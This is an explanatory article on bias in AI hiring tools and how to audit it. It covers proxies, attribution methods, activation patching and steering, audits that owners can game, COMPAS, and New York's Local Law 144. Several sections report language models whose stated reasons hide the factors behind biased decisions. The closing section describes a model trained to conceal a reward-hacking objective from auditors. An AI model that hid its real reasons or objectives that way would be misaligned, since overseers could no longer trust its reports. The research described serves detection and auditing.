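The model selects 80% of group A and 20% of group B. This 60-point gap is wider than the recruiters' own 40-point gap, although the model never receives anyone's group and the recruiters ignored postcodes. The postcode is a proxy because it partly reveals the group, and the recruiters reacted to the group.

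Deleting the postcode as well helps only if no other input carries the same information. Suppose five inputs, such as postcode, school and sports club, each indicate a person's group correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another. A model that follows the majority of the five identifies the group correctly 84% of the time. If the employer deletes any one of them, accuracy falls only to 78%. No single input causes the bias on its own, and some of them may have a legitimate use.

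*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research that found commercial hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when their inputs exclude protected traits. The problem is harder to solve for a language model that reads whole résumés, because nobody can list every phrase that might hint at an applicant's race or sex.

### Feature-importance explanations

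A feature-importance explanation gives each input a number for how much it contributed to a decision. Methods define "contribution" differently, so they can attribute the same decision to different inputs.

Two methods can rank a model's inputs differently even when both calculate correctly. Suppose a model's score is five points per year of experience plus the applicant's test mark. A rejected applicant has two years' experience and a mark of 40, and the average applicant has three years and a mark of 70. A method based on slopes ranks experience first, because an extra year adds five points and an extra mark adds only one. A method that replaces each input in turn with the average ranks the test first, because an average mark would add 30 points and average experience only five.

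Proxies cause a deeper disagreement. Suppose the postcode model also receives each applicant's group but ignores it, and it rejects a member of group B who lives in the South. The model selects 50% of all applicants, so an explanation has to account for a fall from 50% to zero. Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order of adding the inputs, can do this in two ways:

| How the method treats a missing input | Postcode | Group |
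|---|---|---|
| Fills it in at random, ignoring the other input | −50 points | 0 |
| Fills it in with values typical of people who share the other input | −35 points | −15 points |

The calculation in the top row attributes the decision entirely to the postcode, because changing the applicant's group alone would never change it. In the bottom row, learning that she belongs to group B lowers her expected chance from 50% to 20%, because most of group B lives in the South. Learning her postcode then lowers it to zero. If the postcode comes first, it lowers her chance from 50% to zero, and learning her group changes nothing. Averaging the two orders attributes 15 percentage points of the fall to her group and 35 to her postcode.

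The top row accurately describes the model's arithmetic, but someone who read only that row could conclude that group had nothing to do with the decision. The bottom row shows the connection by assigning part of the decision to an input the model doesn't use. An employer could publish either row and call it the Shapley value. Companies can also use such explanations to make an unfair model look fair, according to research cited in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025).

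### Activation patching

Feature importance covers only a model's inputs. To find which internal parts matter, researchers can change the model's activations, the values it calculates for a particular input, while it runs. In activation patching, they disrupt these activations and then restore them one part at a time.

Yahia and colleagues used this method in their study of how stereotypes develop during training. They measured a model's preference as the difference between the log probabilities of a stereotyped sentence and its opposite, averaged per token. The procedure has three runs:

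1. In the clean run, the model processes both sentences normally, and the researchers save its activations at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the word naming the group, which makes the group harder for the model to identify.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the saved activations at one token and layer.

The result is the share of the lost preference that the repair recovers:

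share recovered = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In a version of OLMo 2 with a billion weights, the preference for gender stereotypes was 0.241 without noise and 0.145 with it. Restoring the first layer's output at the group word raised the preference to about 0.212, recovering about 70% of the drop (0.067 of 0.096).

The noise removed only 40% of the preference, and the repair restored 70% of that, or about 28% of the original. The 60% that remained under the noise may be a general preference for the stereotyped wording, whichever group it describes, or the noise may not have hidden the group completely. Restoring the group word so early also comes close to undoing the noise, so the 70% figure is weak evidence about what the model does with the word later.

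Comparing different components is more informative. A layer of a language model contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The table shows what share of the lost gender preference each repair recovered at the group word, in models that had not yet been post-trained.

| Model | Whole first layer | MLPs in the first few layers | Attention in the first few layers |
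|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 70% | 14% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 68% | 59% | 1% |

For Qwen2.5, the MLP and attention shares add up to 153%, so they can't be portions of a whole. Either repair alone recovers most of the preference in that model, but neither alone recovers much in OLMo 2. An engineer who has located a bias in one model can't assume that it is in the same place in another.

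The location of a bias within a model is distinct from its source. Two hiring models trained on the same prejudiced labels with different random seeds might carry the bias in different layers. The same layer might also carry a bias from labels in one model and from web text in another. An engineer needs to know the bias's location to repair a finished model and its source to prevent it in the next one.

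Patching can sometimes narrow down the source of a bias as well. For example, the earlier finding that activations from before post-training also work in the post-trained model suggests that the bias came from an earlier stage of training.

### Hiring decisions under realistic conditions

Once researchers know how a model represents a trait, they can try to stop that representation from affecting decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this on language models that decided which applicants to interview. They gave each model the same résumés with different names and pronouns, along with one of four instructions not to discriminate.

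In a simple test, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With material from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants over white ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. In Mistral's 24-billion-weight model, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants and women, by up to 12 points.

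The gaps were hard to predict. The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but it returned when they were instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page was the cause, but deleting it made little difference.

Models could also infer race from a proxy. The researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Open models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college can signal other things, such as prestige, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

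### Editing internal directions

To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks first ran the open models on a separate set of invented scenarios and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction in the model's internal values. They then moved every applicant to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

new activations = old activations − (position − midpoint) × direction

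If the groups' average positions along the direction are 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2. The edit moves an applicant at 3.4 down by 1.4 and one at 0.8 up by 1.2, so both end at 2. Everything unrelated to the direction stays the same. The researchers made this edit for race and gender at every layer and token.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It also reduced the gap between colleges, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. This is the best evidence that the models were inferring race from the college, and it suggests that an internal edit can reduce bias from proxies nobody has listed.

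The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, it raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias, but closing a 12-point gap entirely by raising the lower group's rate would raise the overall rate by only about 6 points. The edit must also have made this model more lenient in general.

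Other work gives mixed support. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt to erase racial information from two smaller models, which roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the prompt was reworded. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes a way to push activations away from a sensitive trait, and treats the choice of how strongly to push as a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. These edits require access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model can't make them.

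### What later tests found

The closest replication, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), supports the original finding about bias. It tested seven models on the same collection of résumés. Five favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, mostly without citing this in their reasoning. The gaps were smaller (3 to 5 percentage points), which fits the earlier finding that written reasoning can reduce them.

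In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found even smaller gaps. They asked 14 models for one-word decisions on 24,024 pairs of applicants whose profiles differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points. Models from 2024 onwards either had no clear racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names by up to 3.01 points, and GPT-5.4-mini had no clear gap by race or gender. The prompts named real firms and jobs but didn't include pages about company culture, so the study tested only part of what Karvonen and Marks had varied.

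Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they compared only finished models, which differ in many other ways. Testing the idea would require comparing the same model before and after post-training.

The direction of a bias can also depend on the task, so a model could favour women for interviews and still assign them lower salaries. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Estimates for the male versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average. Part of the gap came from wording, because the researchers had described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". When the descriptions were identical, male names and pronouns still raised estimates in three of four models playing an ordinary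 recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

None of these three studies tested the internal edit. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, did examine a model's internals and found a possible problem even though its decisions looked fair. They gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, identical except for racially associated names, to Gemma-3 12B. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. But the gap between its activations for the two kinds of name grew through successive layers, then dropped sharply at the last one.

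The researchers then took 32 approved applications with white-associated names and pushed the model's activations towards the average for Black-associated names. In the middle layers, a strong enough push turned almost all the approvals into rejections. Pushing rejected applications with Black-associated names the other way produced few approvals. The asymmetry was reversed in Qwen2.5, and the method gave no reliable results in Llama 3.1.

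Differences between names associated with the same race had much less effect, so the signal seems to concern race. However, some of these pushes were 40 times the average difference between the groups, so although the model's decisions can depend on this signal, they may not do so in ordinary use. Tripathy and Buckmann also used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a long list of features, to try to break the signal into parts they could interpret. None of the features that differed between the groups had a recognisable racial meaning. An engineer may therefore be able to push a model along a direction without knowing which components produce it.

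### Whether a model's stated reasons can be trusted

Reading a language model's stated reasons would be a much easier way to find a bias if those reasons were complete, but in Karvonen and Marks's tests they were not. In settings where the commercial models' decisions were clearly biased, the researchers searched the models' explanations for any mention of race or gender, both by keyword and with another model, and found none. They also found none when they examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender.

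In one case the model accepted a résumé describing a military career in IT under the name "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé under the name "Todd Baker". Its reasoning cited transferable skills for Williams and a lack of experience at modern technology companies for Baker. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only one.

Models vary in how often they mention such factors. In the tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, GPT-4.1 cited one race-related factor in 6% of its ordinary responses, and Grok 4.1 Fast cited it in 67.5%. But Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant, which doesn't show whether the background affected the decision.

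Researchers have measured the problem more broadly by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. If a hint changes the model's answer, a complete account of its reasoning should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and found that they acknowledged influential hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. An earlier evaluation that Young cites put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 25%. By a simple keyword count, acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a user who sees only the answer misses most of them.

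These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. The strictest, which required the hint to play a real part in the stated reasoning, gave a rate of 69.7%. The other two gave 74.4% and 82.6%. For one model, the classifiers differed by more than 30 percentage points. Hints are more noticeable than names, so even a model that reliably reports hints might not report the effect of a name.

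Training can make models' reports about themselves more accurate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different attributes when making choices, then asked the models how much each attribute mattered. The correlation between the reported and real weights was about 0.5, and it rose to about 0.75 after additional training on accurate reports. The reports therefore accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the weights before the additional training and just over half after it. It is unclear whether the models were monitoring their decisions or recalling a fact about themselves that they had learned in training.

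A model's stated reason can still be useful. An investigator has an excellent lead if the model writes that it rejected someone because of her sex, but learns very little if it doesn't mention sex.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people should avoid these difficulties by using models simple enough to understand directly. A separate explanation of an opaque model can't match it in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches 90% of the model's decisions is wrong about the other 10%, and a rejected applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

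Rudin also rejects the common assumption that readable models must be less accurate. When the data consists of meaningful variables, such as age or the number of previous offences, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Her best-known example is a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses only age, sex and criminal history, but is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some US courts use. One rule predicts re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20. Many people would object to using sex this way, and they can challenge the rule because they can see it.

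This argument is strong for credit scores and similar systems that use a modest number of well-defined inputs, but weaker for systems that read free text or images, where a word or pixel means little on its own. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* is one attempt to extend the idea, but nobody can check a language model by hand the way they could check a short list of rules.

An employer could use a language model to extract qualifications and experience from each résumé and a published formula to score them. People could check the formula, but the language model might still describe the same career more generously under one name than another. Tripathy and Buckmann warn that bias could spread in this way through credit systems that combine language models with conventional ones.

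Readable rules can also contain proxies. The hiring model at the start of this section amounts to a single rule that selects applicants from the North and rejects those from the South. Anyone can understand the rule, but they would need to know who lives in each postcode to discover that it selects 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

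## Audits that only query the system

An auditor does not need to read a hiring model's rules to discover that it selects 80% of one group and 20% of another. She can send it applications, record its decisions, and compare the results for the two groups. This requires only black-box access, which is usually all that outsiders get. The method can show that a gap exists and roughly how large it is, but it is much weaker at finding the cause, and it can fail if the system's owner wants to mislead the auditor.

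### Sampled and matched inputs

In a sampled audit, the auditor draws real applications at random from each group, so the difference in selection rates between groups estimates the gap applicants face. In a matched audit, she sends pairs of applications that are identical except for one detail, such as the applicant's name, and counts how often the decision changes.

A sampled audit needs enough applications to rule out chance. If the model selects shares p_A and p_B of the two groups and the auditor draws n people from each, the margin of error at 95% confidence is approximately

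margin = 1.96 × √([p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / n)

Suppose an auditor measures selection rates of 30% and 24% for two groups. With 1,675 people in each group, she can report a gap of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3 points. With only 400 in each, the margin is just over 6 points, so she can't rule out a gap of zero. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, so a margin of 1.5 points would require 6,700 per group.

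A matched audit often needs fewer queries, because the two versions of an application share everything else that affects the decision. Suppose the model selects only the first version in 7% of pairs and only the second in 1%. The gap is again 6 points, but about 330 pairs are enough for a margin of error of 3 points. The decision would differ between the two versions in about 26 of those pairs, favouring one group in 23 and the other in 3. If the name made no systematic difference, fewer than one audit in 10,000 would produce a split at least that uneven.

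However, a matched audit can miss a bias that works through a proxy. The model that selects applicants from the North and rejects those from the South would pass, because changing the name but not the postcode never changes the decision. A sampled audit would find that model's 60-point gap. But it would also find a gap in a model that made no mistakes, if one group had a larger share of able applicants. An auditor who can run both audits should probably do so.

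Made-up applications also have to resemble real ones. Karvonen and Marks found that a model can treat groups alike in a simple test but not with realistic prompts.

### Behaviour too rare to see

Random queries are a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a system misbehaves on a fraction r of inputs, the chance that n random queries all miss it is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs about

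n ≈ 3 / r

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Behaviour that occurs on one input in 1,000 takes about 3,000 queries to find, and behaviour that occurs on one in a million takes about 3 million. Even then, a single sighting says almost nothing about whether the behaviour affects one group more than another.

By the same formula, an auditor who finds no problem in 3,000 random queries can be 95% confident only that the problem affects fewer than about one in 1,000 answers. A service that answers 10 million requests a day could still give up to 10,000 bad answers in that time.

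These figures depend on the auditor's inputs resembling those that users send. They don't apply to backdoors with unusual triggers, and no feasible number of queries would expose the undetectable backdoors described earlier. An auditor with a specific suspicion can concentrate on the inputs most likely to confirm it, but she can't then treat the share of bad answers she gets as the rate users experience.

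### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a proprietary score used to predict re-arrest. The reporters couldn't query the system, so they obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who faced no new charges, 44.9% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

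Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the scores were about equally reliable for both groups. Of the defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to face new charges. Both sides had their figures right, and a simplified example shows how that can happen:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People arrested again | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
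| People with a high score | 600 | 300 |
| Share of high scorers arrested again | 360 of 600 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Share of people not arrested again who had a high score | 240 of 500 (48%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

A high score is equally reliable in both groups, but among people who will not be arrested again, those in Group 1 are nearly three times as likely to get one. When rearrest rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can have the same reliability, false positive rate and false negative rate in both. More data from Broward County could not have settled which of these measures the courts should care about.

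The dispute over the cause was a factual one about how the score was calculated. ProPublica had reported that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker argued that this conclusion rested on a mistaken assumption about how COMPAS uses age. They tried to reconstruct part of the score from the published data and found that it did not seem to depend on age in the linear way its maker had described. Once they subtracted their estimate of the age component, the scores did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

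A model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so any score that treats youth as a risk factor will produce a racial gap.

This shows that at least two explanations fit the same outputs. It doesn't show that COMPAS is free of racial bias, because criminal history can be a proxy for race, and Rudin and her co-authors lacked many of the score's inputs. Anyone with the formula could have checked how it used age, while outside researchers were still arguing about it four years later.

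### Owners who answer strategically

An audit can also go wrong because the system treats the auditor differently from other users. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that regulators usually have to notify a platform before an audit. They cite a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm that drew criticism after researchers found that the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. Even if a company changed its system for innocent reasons, the auditor would still be measuring a system that most people don't use.

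In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) consider an owner who answers every audit query truthfully and then switches models. The new model has to give the same answers to the audited inputs, since the auditor could send them again, but it can treat every other input differently.

Suppose there are 100 possible applicants in each group and the auditor queries 10 from each. The model selects 3 of the 10 in both groups, so the audit finds no gap in selection rates. A flexible enough model could select all 90 remaining applicants in group A and none of the 90 in group B without changing any audited answer. The selection rates would then be 93% and 3%, a gap of 90 percentage points. The same gap could equally favor group B.

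For models that can fit any pattern of decisions, Godinot and colleagues prove that

range of possible gaps = 2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried)

The range is the distance between the most extreme gaps that the audited answers allow. It can't exceed 2, because a gap can run from −1 (all of group B and none of group A selected) to +1 (all of group A and none of group B selected). In the example, the range is 2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.8, the distance from −0.9 to +0.9.

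The formula doesn't depend on which applicants the auditor picks, so choosing queries cleverly gives no better guarantee than a random sample with the same number from each group. The same is true for an auditor who doesn't know what kind of model the owner uses, because she has to allow for every pattern.

Godinot and colleagues then tested four kinds of model on three datasets, with the auditor querying 10% of the records. The more flexible the model, the more its gap could change after the audit. On two of the datasets, the gap for the most flexible models could change by nearly as much as possible. With simple linear models, the owner could change the gap very little on the two larger datasets.

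These are worst cases, since an employer that hired everyone in one group and nobody in the other would have a useless model. The range shows what an audit can't rule out rather than what an owner is likely to do. Still, regulators have a reason to prefer simple models where they work well, because each query reveals more about the rest of the system. The auditor would have to verify that the owner uses the simple model, which querying alone can't do. Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators to ask for more than black-box access.

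Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study a more dishonest owner, who recognises the audit queries and gives the auditor different answers from those users get. The auditor can defend against this by already knowing some of the correct answers. Suppose she has 500 applications from each group, all with known correct decisions. The real model gets 15% of them wrong and selects 200 people from group A and 120 from group B. To hide that gap, the owner must change at least 80 answers. If 85% of those were right before, the changes create 68 new mistakes and correct 12 old ones, so the error rate rises from 15% to 20.6%. An auditor who knows that good models get about 15% wrong would have reason to be suspicious.

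This defence fails if the owner knows what the auditor will compare its answers with. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that such an owner can always find answers that look both fair and plausible. (They assume that such answers exist, since otherwise the auditor could conclude that the platform was unfair without querying it.) A public dataset therefore gives a regulator no protection, so the regulator needs to collect its own labelled examples and keep them private.

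Even private data offers only partial protection. In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, an owner could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then set an error limit based on the best accuracy they could achieve and let the auditor send up to 5,000 queries. As the number of queries grew, the gap an owner could hide fell to zero for smile detection, but not in the other three settings. Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest owners' models make few mistakes and extra ones are easier to notice. On harder tasks, the accuracy of honest owners' models varies more, so the auditor has to tolerate more errors.

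The labels can also undermine the check. According to the theory, the auditor has no chance of detecting the manipulation if the correct decisions contain no gap between the groups, because answers altered to look fair need not be less accurate than honest ones.

An owner has more trouble deceiving an auditor if it can't tell which queries are hers. She could send them one at a time through ordinary accounts rather than in one batch, and test again later with new inputs to detect whether the model has changed since the audit. These methods would work less well on a language model that can itself distinguish tests from real use.

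### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in its vendor or in an employer that uses it. Employers must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The law took effect in July 2023, and *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

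For tools that select candidates, the central figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

The city's rules include an invented example, and three of its groups show how the ratio works:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
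| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. Many people compare the ratio with 0.8, because US federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) stress in *Auditing the Audits* that this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination.

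The impact ratio is unreliable for small groups. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79 compared with white men. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading figures, but then nobody checks how the tool treats those groups. The ratio is uncertain even with 1,675 people per group, as in the earlier audit. Selection rates of 0.30 and 0.24 give a ratio of 0.8, with a 95% range from about 0.72 to 0.90.

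For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss disparities in whom an employer selects. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and 50 in each group score above the median, so both ratios are 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them belong to group A, it selects 16% of group A and 4% of group B, a ratio of 0.25.

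### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for published audits and found 116, in 44 reports. These covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of the companies without a published audit may not have needed one, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways, so an outsider can't tell whether a company without an audit is breaking the law.

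In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, never by sex alone.

Missing data makes the results less certain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. The city's example leaves 250 such people out of its calculations. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected every one of them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 out of 640 and the impact ratio would be 0.51 instead of 0.84. If the tool had selected them all, the ratio to the white selection rate would be 1.27.

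Gerchick and colleagues made similar calculations for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to one group. They acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Most of the reports (75%) used records of past decisions, so auditors rarely send the tool new queries. Auditors can combine records from several employers, and an employer may rely on an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Another 16% of reports used test data. In some of these, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the results show nothing about how the tool treats people.

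A published audit may show a gap in selection rates across several employers, but it doesn't show whether a particular employer's tool rejects able applicants, or why. One vendor nevertheless wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from any bias.

### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head at the time told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed, and had received few complaints.

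In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% of which never reached DCWP. Hoodline (2026) reports that DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools during the period.

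The 17 cases are only possible violations, and one company could account for several. But all 32 companies had published something, so the sample excludes any employer that ignored the law completely. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, since rejected applicants rarely know how a tool scored them and most of the test complaints were misdirected.

Timko and Schmidt describe the city's response in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of DCI Consulting, which carries out these audits for employers. DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to review audits more thoroughly and use more technical expertise. It declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the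 potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

Fines are also modest for a large company. The maximum is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, although each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used a tool unlawfully every day for a year could owe more than $500,000, but only if the city brought a case. As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

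### Changes in 2026

Enforcement in New York may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to identify any automated hiring tools they use. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but doesn't change what a bias audit must measure.

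A review under US civil rights law can go further than one under Local Law 144, because it can cover whether a hiring test measures what the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the law's protection against disparate impact (unjustified harm to a group, whether or not it is intended) is one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated decisions. Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, writes that the Trump administration is attacking that protection.

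The European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach to systems it classes as high-risk, which include hiring tools. It requires developers to examine their training data for possible biases and to meet duties on risk management and human oversight. But Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed the main deadline for hiring tools and similar systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, without changing the obligations themselves. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only bought itself time.

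## Audits with access to data, weights and training records

An auditor who can only query a hiring model may find a gap in selection rates without learning what caused it or whether anyone intended it. To investigate the cause, she needs more access, for example to the model's weights or the job applications it was trained on. She can then run more tests, but she may still miss a hidden problem, and companies have reasons to refuse her this access.

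### What each kind of access adds

Casper and colleagues list the tests that each level of access makes possible. The table below applies their list to a hiring model.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A question she could investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send applications and record decisions | Does the model select fewer people from group B? |
| Grey-box | Also see the probability behind each decision | Did group B's rejected applicants narrowly miss the cutoff? |
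| White-box | Also read and edit activations, calculate slopes and retrain the model | Do decisions change when she removes the model's representation of group? |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Did most of the rejections in the training data come from one recruiter? |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. One reason is that a commercial system often has several parts, such as a model and a filter that blocks some of its answers. An auditor who sees only the final answers can't tell whether the model treats groups alike or the filter hides the difference.

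White-box access also makes searches for failures more efficient. The auditor can use gradients to find the inputs most likely to make the model fail, or alter its activations directly to look for failures that no known input triggers. She can also retrain the model to reveal abilities that it has kept but doesn't normally display, because training on a few harmful examples can undo most of a language model's safety training.

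Internal access could provide evidence that a bias is absent, which is hard to get from queries. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If auditors can't tell from its activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot probably can't adjust its answers to the user's politics, though the auditors' method might be too weak to detect that information. Detecting such information doesn't prove a bias either. The mortgage model that Tripathy and Buckmann studied represented Black- and white-associated names differently but approved applicants from the two groups at almost the same rate.

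Training data and documentation also help auditors find problems. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful content and child abuse material that others had overlooked. If the documentation shows that a narrow group of people wrote or rated the training answers, the auditor knows which biases to test for first.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) makes a stronger case for black-box access, arguing that it should be the minimum for every audit because it lets auditors measure what the system does. A gap in the model's decisions is a fact about the model, whereas a prejudiced training set may or may not produce a prejudiced model. Auditors can also run the same test on different companies' systems, and repeat it after a company retrains its model.

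Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. So their disagreement with Casper and colleagues is mostly about how much extra access an auditor should usually get. Cen and Alur think full access to the training process is often unnecessary.

### Secrets, security and cost

Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, personal data or model weights. These concerns are reasonable, since nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. Google made a less convincing objection in 2021, when it told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

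To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggest that the developer could run the auditor's tests on its own computers and send back only the results. The auditor could first develop those tests on a mock model with mock data. Even then, some results, such as the products of weights and activations, could let someone reconstruct the weights.

Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors are already bound by confidentiality contracts and rules on conflicts of interest, and AI auditors could be as well. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own staff may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors do, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

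A site visit by specialists costs more than a batch of queries, and Cen and Alur point out that auditors have limited money and expertise. An auditor given terabytes of data and two weeks to study it may learn less than one who asks for three specific files.

Casper and colleagues mainly describe what auditors could do with more access. Researchers have tested whether auditors succeed in practice by planting problems in models and asking auditors to find them.

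### Searching for planted behaviour

In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and trained it not to disclose it. The objective was reward hacking, or getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Four teams with different access then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

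The exercise also introduced a way to extract information that a model has been trained to keep secret. Investigators have the model write the user's next message instead of its own, because that message may reveal what the model withholds when it writes as the assistant.

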